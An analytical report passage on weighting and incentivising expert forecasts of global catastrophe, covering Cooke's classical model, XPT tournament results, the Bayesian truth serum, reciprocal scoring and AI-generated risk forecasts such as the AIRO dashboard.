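Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert put the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, so they deserve equal weight, and their pooled chance of heads is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert's forecast fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second's. The pooled chance of heads then rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the missing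 tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so every removed toss gets a chance of only 32%.

In their own test, Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weighting won in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the collection to 49 studies, and performance weighting won in 42 of them.

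The same team tested whether experts' scores differed only by luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts with no consistent skill. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, at least across one set of related questions.

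These results are good evidence for the method, but the gain is mostly in precision. On new questions, the performance-weighted pools had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They scored better overall because their information scores were much higher. Cooke and colleagues also compared the pools' medians with the true answers, and by their figures the typical error was only about 13% larger with equal weights. Cooke devised the model and co-wrote most of these validation studies, which mainly use the model's own scores to evaluate it.

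A different score could favour different people. Cooke gives the example of two forecasters who each predict the chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of those given 15%, and so on. The second gives every rainy day a chance of at least 50% and every dry day a lower one. The second gets the better quadratic score (0.835 against 0.665). Cooke takes this as a reason to distrust the quadratic score, but the second forecaster would be more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

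### Collapsing ice sheets

Scientists have used the classical model for large natural hazards, including the long eruption on Montserrat that began in 1995. A 2018 study applied it to the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. In one question, reproduced in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, experts had to assume that the world warms by 5 °C by 2100 and give 5%, 50% and 95% values, in millimetres, for the effects on sea level of new snow, meltwater and ice sliding into the sea.

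Nobody can check the experts' forecasts for decades, so the analysts used 16 seed questions to weight the 20 experts. Cooke and colleagues say that agreeing on the best seed questions took longer than producing them. They later recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts received any weight in any of these recalculations, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. Leaving out three questions could therefore move all the weight from one expert to another.

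An earlier ice-sheet study, with ten experts and 11 seed questions, had a similar problem. In one version of the weighting, the pool's scores were identical to the best expert's. When Colson and Cooke tested this study on new questions, performance weighting scored 12% below equal weighting. It did about as badly for a panel on volcanic eruptions. These two studies show that performance weighting can replace the bias of a whole panel with the opinions of one or two people, but two of 33 studies are too few to show that it fails on large hazards.

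Critics may also misunderstand where the weights come from. Two critics thought that the analysts of an ice-sheet study had weighted experts by self-rated expertise. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that the questionnaire asked for self-ratings but the analysis did not use them. Weighting by self-rated expertise would not counter selection, since the most committed members of a community may rate themselves highest.

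### The XPT's resolved questions

The closest test for catastrophe forecasting is the set of 38 resolved XPT questions, on which experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts did better on AI.

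| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

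Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air that year, the superforecasters' median was 32 times the true amount and the experts' was 60 times.

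Members of the public did worse than either group, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suited those rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend.

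The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. When an analyst reweights a pool, its mean changes by

correlation between weights and estimates × (standard deviation of weights / average weight) × standard deviation of estimates

Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the weights have a standard deviation of half their average, and the correlation between estimates and weights is 0.05. Reweighting then moves the mean by 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 percentage points. Very uneven weights could move it further, but the direction would depend largely on chance.

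The near-zero correlation means that neither side can claim that its record on these questions supports its view of extinction. Short-run skill could still be relevant to long-run risk, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and such noise would hide a modest relationship.

### Which group would gain from recent AI forecasts?

An analyst pooling estimates of AI risk might measure past accuracy using only the questions about AI. The experts would then gain weight, but how much depends on whether the four results are independent. Suppose the analyst weights each group by the probability it gave to what happened. If the results were independent, the analyst would multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts would get about 65 times the superforecasters' weight. If all four results reflected a single surprise, that AI was improving faster than expected,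 the experts would get only about 2.8 times the superforecasters' weight.

The second figure is probably closer to the truth. Calleo shows that the classical model goes wrong when seed questions share a cause, because one unexpected development can make a well-calibrated expert fail many of them at once. In simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, on subjects such as political violence and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Each additional question of the same kind adds less information. In Calleo's model, if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand questions carry no more information than about 15 independent ones.

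In the XPT, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Weighting the two medians equally gives 1.7%. Giving the experts 2.8 times the weight of the superforecasters raises that to 2.3%, and giving them 65 times the weight raises it to just under 3%. Even the strongest version of the evidence less than doubles the equal-weight estimate, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the forecasts it combines.

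People who expected fast progress were also more accurate in newer forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most of what the leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

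Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing in about 2054. According to Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

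Todd's comparison is informal, and Todd chose which forecasts to include. Some other forecasts did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for the best result on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%. The actual best result was 40.7%. The median was also roughly right on three other benchmarks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, so a forecaster who expected everything to change quickly would have scored worse on those questions.

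On AI capabilities, performance weighting would increase the weight of company leaders most, then AI experts, and reduce that of superforecasters. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, but this self-selected group forecast capabilities more accurately than the outsiders meant to correct its bias. However, company leaders benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and they can see unreleased models, so their record may reflect inside information more than judgement.

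Forecasters who were right about AI progress may also still be wrong about its danger. Someone who accepts the median LEAP expert's figures for an AI catastrophe by 2100 (10% if progress is rapid, 2% if it is slow) and raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% should raise their overall estimate from 4% to 8%. Past accuracy about the speed of progress can justify that change, but it cannot show whether 10% is the right figure for the rapid scenario. An analyst could therefore weight forecasters by accuracy when estimating the speed of progress, and combine their estimates of the danger at each speed separately.

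### Events with no precedents

Seed questions are useful only if they test the skill that the main question needs. A volcanologist's forecasts of last year's activity test knowledge of the same volcano that may erupt next year. For existential risk, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Questions about benchmark scores, for example, test understanding of AI progress but not the ability to judge the danger from it.

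It also takes too long to tell good forecasters of rare events from bad ones. Suppose one person puts the annual chance of nuclear war at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. After ten years without a nuclear war, the first person's forecasts gave that outcome a 99% probability and the second's gave it 90%, so the first deserves only about 1.1 times the second's weight. It would take about 254 years without a nuclear war for that ratio to reach ten.

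Cooke's quantiles do not solve this, because their outermost bins test calibration at a probability of 5%. Someone can be well calibrated at 5% and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about an event as unlikely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, which the median XPT superforecaster put at 0.01%. Analysts can also ask about smaller, related events, such as laboratory accidents or border clashes. But in the XPT, biorisk experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for deadly laboratory escapes and differed a hundredfold on extinction, so scores on the escapes would not have shown which group was right about extinction.

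The classical model also cannot give weight to experts whom the organisers never invited. The panels in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies had between four and 21 members. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending questionnaires to a long list of experts and hoping for enough replies, which makes it harder to enlarge a panel. They prefer interviews or supervised meetings.

### What the 2030 questions could add

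The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, almost eight years after the forecasts. They cover global temperature, labour force participation in rich countries, spending on computer research in the United States, health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, and the use of nuclear weapons. The institute can then check whether the forecasters who were accurate by 2025 were also accurate over the longer period, and whether the best medium-run forecasters have distinctive views on extinction.

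The two groups disagree sharply on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91). A yes would also partly repeat what the benchmark results have already shown about the speed of AI progress. The questions on health emergencies and nuclear weapons would provide more independent evidence, but few such events happen in a decade.

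## Can people be rewarded for honest estimates of events that will never be scored?

Organisers can pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's, without waiting to see whether an event happens. In experiments, such payments have made people more honest about what they know, and their answers have been about as accurate as those of people paid for accuracy. But those experiments mostly used questions whose answers the researchers could check. For questions about extinction, the payments can only tie a person's answer to the views of some group, so the choice of group still affects the result.

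Paying for accuracy on a question about extinction would reward forecasters for understating the risk. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of extinction by 2100, and an organiser promises a payment in 2101 that shrinks as the forecaster's Brier score rises. The money is worthless if humanity dies out, so only the score in a surviving world matters. In that world, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 0% scores 0, so 0% is the most profitable answer whatever the forecaster believes. A catastrophe that leaves survivors avoids this problem, but the payment still comes too late to be much of an incentive. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1,000 in 2100 is worth about $27 today.

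Forecasters with nothing at stake may put in little effort or shift their estimates towards what colleagues expect. Payments based on other people's answers target both problems. They do much less about selection into the field, because a careful and candid forecaster may still have joined because of a belief they already held.

### Paying for answers that are more common than expected

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a payment rule called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents choose one answer from a list and also predict what share of respondents will choose each answer. These predictions, as MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* explains, reveal what people know about other people's knowledge. Each answer then earns

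answer score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Respondents also get a score for their own predictions, which is zero if they are perfect and negative otherwise:

prediction score = the sum over all answers of actual share × ln(own predicted share / actual share)

Suppose a survey asks whether the risk of some catastrophe exceeds 5%. Everyone predicts that 20% of respondents will say yes, but 30% do. Respondents who say yes gain ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41 points, because that answer was more common than predicted, even though most respondents said no. Those who say no receive ln(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13. Everyone also loses about 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction. All the scores add up to zero, so respondents are competing with one another for points.

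People expect to do better under this rule by answering honestly because their own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out believing that the share of respondents who privately put the risk above 5% is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. Someone who puts the risk above 5% then thinks 40% is twice as likely as 20%, and so expects a share of 33%. Someone who puts it below 5% expects 29%. The group's collective prediction falls between the two, so people who put the risk above 5% expect their view to be more common than the group predicts. By the formula, they expect to gain 0.05 by saying yes and to lose 0.06 by saying no. People who put the risk below 5% expect to gain 0.01 by saying no and to lose 0.10 by saying yes.

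This argument requires a large sample, honest answers from the other respondents and, as in Aumann's theorem, a common prior. The rule also needs a list of possible answers, so an organiser would have to divide probabilities into ranges.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the truth serum mainly by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. People whose pay depended on the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer of the fake items than control groups did, even when they had a competing incentive to exaggerate. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study by Morgan Frank and co-authors, which also found that the truth serum made people more honest in online surveys.

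People know whether they have heard of a brand, so a false claim to recognise it is usually an exaggeration. A bad estimate of extinction risk is more likely to be an honest mistake, which paying people to be honest cannot correct. The truth serum might still help with experts like those in Manheim's unpublished study, who feared for their reputations, if the payments were large enough to outweigh that fear.

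### Peer prediction and the "surprisingly popular" answer

With peer prediction, respondents only report what they observed, and the organiser works out what each report implies about the next one. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed the method for feedback such as product reviews. Suppose half of all restaurants are good, and 80% of diners enjoy a good restaurant while 30% enjoy a bad one. The chance that a second diner will enjoy the meal is about 66% if the first did and about 41% if the first did not. The organiser treats the first diner's review as a forecast of 66% or 41% and pays the diner by how well that forecast fits the second diner's review. This rewards honesty because an honest review produces the better forecast.

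The method also rewards diners who agree to praise every restaurant, because their answers match. Gao, Mao and co-authors tested a version of it in a repeated online game (*Trick or Treat*, 2014). Players under the scheme often coordinated on answers that carried no information, whereas most players without it told the truth. For catastrophe forecasts, the organiser would also need to know how forecasters' evidence relates to the true risk, as the restaurant example assumes for diners, but nobody knows this for extinction.

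The "surprisingly popular" method asks the same two questions as the truth serum, but uses the responses to find the right answer rather than to set payments. It picks the answer that is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 60% of people wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 90% to agree with them. The other 40% know the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 70% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70%, or 82%. Only 60% choose it, so the method picks Harrisburg even though Philadelphia won the vote.

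Prelec, Seung and McCoy introduced this method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They tested it on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses by dermatologists and the prices of artworks, and the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. It works when people who know the right answer also know that many others will get it wrong. On AI risk, both sides think they understand the other's mistake. In the 22-person adversarial collaboration, each group could describe the other's arguments fairly well, so it is unclear which side has the knowledge the method relies on.

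### Scoring forecasters against another group

Reciprocal scoring was designed for forecasts that nobody can check. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records, divide them into two groups that cannot communicate with each other, and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer people would choose without communicating. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the Schelling point should be the most accurate answer.

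People could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number, so once two have settled on any of these numbers, the third gains nothing by choosing a different one.

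The lazy answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard and believes that all forecasters who work hard will reach the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for catastrophe, because experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) still disagreed widely after months of work.

Karger and colleagues also note that a forecaster with private evidence, such as an important article in an obscure language, has no reason to use it if the other group will miss it. They suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. They also recommend hiding who is on each team, so that friends on opposite teams can't coordinate their answers.

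### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned people to three payment schemes. The first offered $100 to each of the five most accurate forecasters. The second, the reciprocal scheme, offered the same prizes to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third, a control, gave $100 to each of five people chosen by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions, with prizes for accuracy.

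| Group | People | Median error of best guesses | Median error of full forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. Each full forecast has five numbers, running from a low estimate to a high one, that show how uncertain the person was. On best guesses, reciprocal scoring did about as well as prizes for accuracy, and both did significantly better than the lottery. On full forecasts, reciprocal scoring did significantly worse than prizes for accuracy, but still better than the lottery.

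This is good evidence that people work as hard to match a capable panel as to match reality. The typical participant spent 44 minutes on the survey under reciprocal scoring, 41 minutes with prizes for accuracy and 37 minutes in the control group. But the superforecasters on the panel had their own reasons to be accurate, since the true answers would be available within weeks. If the questions were about extinction, neither the participants nor the panel would ever learn the answers.

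The other test came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 and how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change that number. They had two weeks, worked alone for the first four days, and earned more the closer they came to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths prevented in 2020.

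Both teams could see the same published models and news, so their agreement does not show that they were right. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths. The actual number was just under 379,000, which was close to their 75th percentile and within the range they considered plausible. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but just under 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

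Later research supported some of the forecasters' policy rankings, such as the low rank for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to their top single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, though researchers often studied orders less strict than the one in the question. The test also had no comparison group paid under a different scheme, so we can't tell from it whether reciprocal scoring improved the forecasts.

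Afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their true beliefs by an average of 15%. That is small compared with the gaps between opposing camps on extinction. However, the two teams were made up of similar people, so few forecasters had reason to expect the other team to disagree strongly with them.

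### Did the best predictors in the XPT judge better?

The main evidence on how skill at predicting other people's forecasts relates to estimates of catastrophe comes from the XPT, which rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who did this more accurately, which it calls having higher *intersubjective accuracy*, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

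People who are good at predicting what others will say may have better judgement in general. Predicting others' answers requires understanding their arguments and noticing when one's own view is unusual, which should also help with forecasting events. People who do it well have tended to be more accurate on short-range questions too, though nobody knows whether this extends to distant ones. Karger and colleagues argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for measuring this skill because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

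But the result could also arise without any difference in skill. If all participants assumed that others thought as they did, those closest to the typical view would make the best predictions. Superforecasters mostly gave low estimates, and if the dropout rates given earlier are right, they outnumbered experts by about 72 to 39 at the end. Low estimates were therefore typical of the group. With a larger share of experts, people with high estimates could have looked like the better predictors.

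*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament by Karger and colleagues, also reports that people with strong concerns about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This would happen if they assumed that others shared their concerns. The overestimate doesn't necessarily show poor reasoning, because the truth serum relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A concerned person who mostly talks to concerned colleagues would have even more such evidence, all from a skewed sample.

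The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who were more accurate on the tournament's resolved questions did not give lower estimates of catastrophe, so those questions give little support to the idea that better judgement explains the result.

A stronger test would score people separately on how well they predict superforecasters' estimates and experts' estimates. If people with low estimates predicted even the experts' high estimates better than people with high estimates did, they could not have done so by assuming that everyone agreed with them. This would show that they understood both groups better, but not that their own estimates of the risk were right.

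### What happens in a skewed pool

The truth serum can reward dishonesty when communities have different priors. An expert who believes the risk exceeds 5%, on a panel of sceptics, might think that only 10% of the panel will say so, but that the sceptics, having read alarming headlines, will predict 20%. The expert would then expect to score ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69, for an honest yes and ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, for a dishonest no. This could not happen with a common prior, because people who hold an opinion would expect it to be at least as common as others predict.

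A skewed pool can also make a view look surprisingly popular. In the field of 1,000 people from the start of this report, 10% give the higher estimate of 20%, compared with 77% of the community of 39. Suppose an organiser surveys only the community, and its members, unaware of how unusual they are, predict that 10% will give the higher estimate. The higher estimate then scores ln(0.77/0.10), or about 2, and the "surprisingly popular" method selects it, entirely because of who was surveyed.

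With reciprocal scoring, the organiser's choice of reference group affects the answers directly. In the mathematical model of Karger and colleagues, forecasters care about being right and about winning the prize. If *w* is the share of their concern that goes to the prize, their best answer is

(1 − *w*) × own belief + *w* × the answer they expect from the reference group

The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, so forecasters expect the reference group to agree with them, and they report what they believe. But forecasters may know that a reference group was selected and expect it to disagree with them. For example, a forecaster who believes the risk is 5% could be scored against the whole field, whose median is 1%, or against the community, whose median is 20%.

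| Weight on the prize | Best answer when scored against the field | Best answer when scored against the community |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 1.8% | 17% |
| 100% | 1% | 20% |

When the prize has a weight of 80%, the same belief leads to answers that differ by a factor of more than nine. A larger prize motivates more effort, but it also moves the forecaster's answer further from their belief.

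Scoring two opposing groups against each other does not solve the problem. Suppose people in one group believe 1%, people in the other believe 20%, each group knows what the other believes, and everyone gives the prize 80% of the weight when choosing an answer. Each group moves towards the answer it expects from the other, and they end up at about 9.4% and 11.6%. The groups appear to nearly agree, although nobody has changed their mind. Both answers are also close to the midpoint of the two beliefs, regardless of how many people in the field hold each belief, so the result depends on which two groups the organiser paired.

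Karger and colleagues describe a variation, which they attribute to Scoblic and co-authors, that makes the choice of groups more visible. Scoblic's team identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. In a study of catastrophe, forecasters would separately predict the estimates of the field, the risk community and the superforecasters, and also give their own. This would keep their beliefs separate from their predictions, but they would be paid only for the predictions.

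### A prediction that looked like a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute encountered this difference in 2025, in the first results from LEAP, its panel on AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the report first presented as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match.

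titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario if it happened and 20% would choose it if it did not. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The institute planned to score answers by squared error, for which 36% is the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case.

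Under the same assumptions, the published figure could have been very misleading. An expert who expected those voting patterns and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is about 23%. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability, and titotal suspects that many others did the same.

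The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a count of votes can be scored. Ezra Karger added that a stubborn panellist who would call any future "rapid" can still usefully predict what the others will say. Karger also argued that the problem did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that this one question, out of 18, did not invalidate the rest.

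The vote in 2030 will also depend on who is still on the panel. If people who see rapid progress are more likely to stay, they will raise the share that counts as the right answer. titotal recommends asking experts directly how likely each scenario is, then asking a separate question, which the institute can score, about the panel's verdict.

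## Do forecasts made by AI models avoid the problem?

AI models avoid only part of the problem. Models don't choose a field to work in, so a belief about catastrophe can't have drawn them into this one. But they learn from text, and much of the text about catastrophe comes from people who chose to write about it. On ordinary questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Their forecasts of catastrophe by 2050 and 2100 are two to three times as high as those of LEAP's experts, and we can't yet tell whether the difference comes from better judgement or from selection in the text they learned from.

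Models also have practical advantages over a panel. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports hundreds of models' answers to one of the AI Impacts questions. Of the 3,330 calls, 96.7% produced a usable answer, whereas only 15% of the machine-learning authors invited to the original survey replied. The calls cost about $35 in total, less than AI Impacts offered a single respondent.

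### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI models. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, with at most one model per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

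According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model makes forecasts weekly. It chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of key sources. AIRO publishes each model's forecasts and their unweighted median. The table compares the medians from 10 September with those of LEAP's experts, who answered similar questions in May and June.

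| Death of at least 10% of humanity | AI as the cause: models | AI as the cause: LEAP experts | Any cause: models | Any cause: LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The experts' figures here are overall estimates that assume no particular pace of AI progress. AIRO also covers AI-enabled disempowerment and smaller harms from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. The smaller harms can reach a threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage (for example, 100,000 deaths or $220 billion), so forecasts of them are not forecasts of deaths alone.

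The models' figures for 2100 are very close to those of the XPT's experts (12% and 20%) and much higher than the superforecasters'. Many of those experts came from risk-focused communities, so the models may reproduce the views of the people whose estimates they could have been used to check. The match could also be a coincidence. A first test would be to count how often the models list the XPT or similar surveys among their key sources.

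The four forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, and neither of those could exceed 7.5%, so three of the models gave at least 4.5%. The ensemble's forecast therefore depends heavily on which models qualify.

The medians are consistent in that they rise with the time horizon and the risk from any cause always exceeds the risk from AI. But subtracting the AI figures from the totals implies that other causes have a 0.03% chance of producing a catastrophe in the first 12 months, then an average of about 0.18% a year until the end of 2030, and about 0.09% a year from then until 2050. There is no obvious reason for the danger from nuclear war and pandemics to rise sixfold after the first year and later halve. Some of the pattern may arise because medians don't subtract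 exactly and AI could contribute indirectly to other disasters. The models may also treat a year without catastrophe as the default, which works well for short-run questions.

For AIRO's conditional questions, each model forecasts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then estimates the risk if the score turns out higher or lower than its median forecast. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the ensemble, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the experts' estimate for 2030 was about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, but those scenarios were much further apart.

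### How well AI systems forecast ordinary events

The institute tests AI forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Half are "dataset" questions, generated from series such as stock prices, and half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) still found superforecasters modestly ahead of the best model.

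By July 2026, several AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On the whole benchmark, the p-value for a difference from superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value does not prove equal skill, but the performance estimates were also close.

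Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the Forecasting Research Institute had compared improving AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in a single exercise in July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. The institute accepts that its statistical method for linking the old and new questions becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a forecaster adds that if enough AI systems try, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. A commenter on the institute's October 2025 results thought the comparison was unfair to the AI, because it set one model against the median of a group.

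Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids relying on an old baseline by giving current professionals and AI systems the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

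Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 cup. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer cup. De Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they are less stringent than a head-to-head test.

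These results make near-parity on short-run questions hard to dispute, but not all of them concern the models that AIRO uses. The best entrants are often specialised systems in which a program guides one or more models through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In November, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind these systems.

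### Are the models forecasting or copying?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the recent market price for each market question, so a system can score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices the model was shown. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market while relying heavily on market-based trackers.

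The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with market prices and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the prices. None was demonstrably more accurate after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the market before that correction.

ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models were less sophisticated than the leading systems, which can search for information, but much of a model's apparent skill can still come from other people's forecasts.

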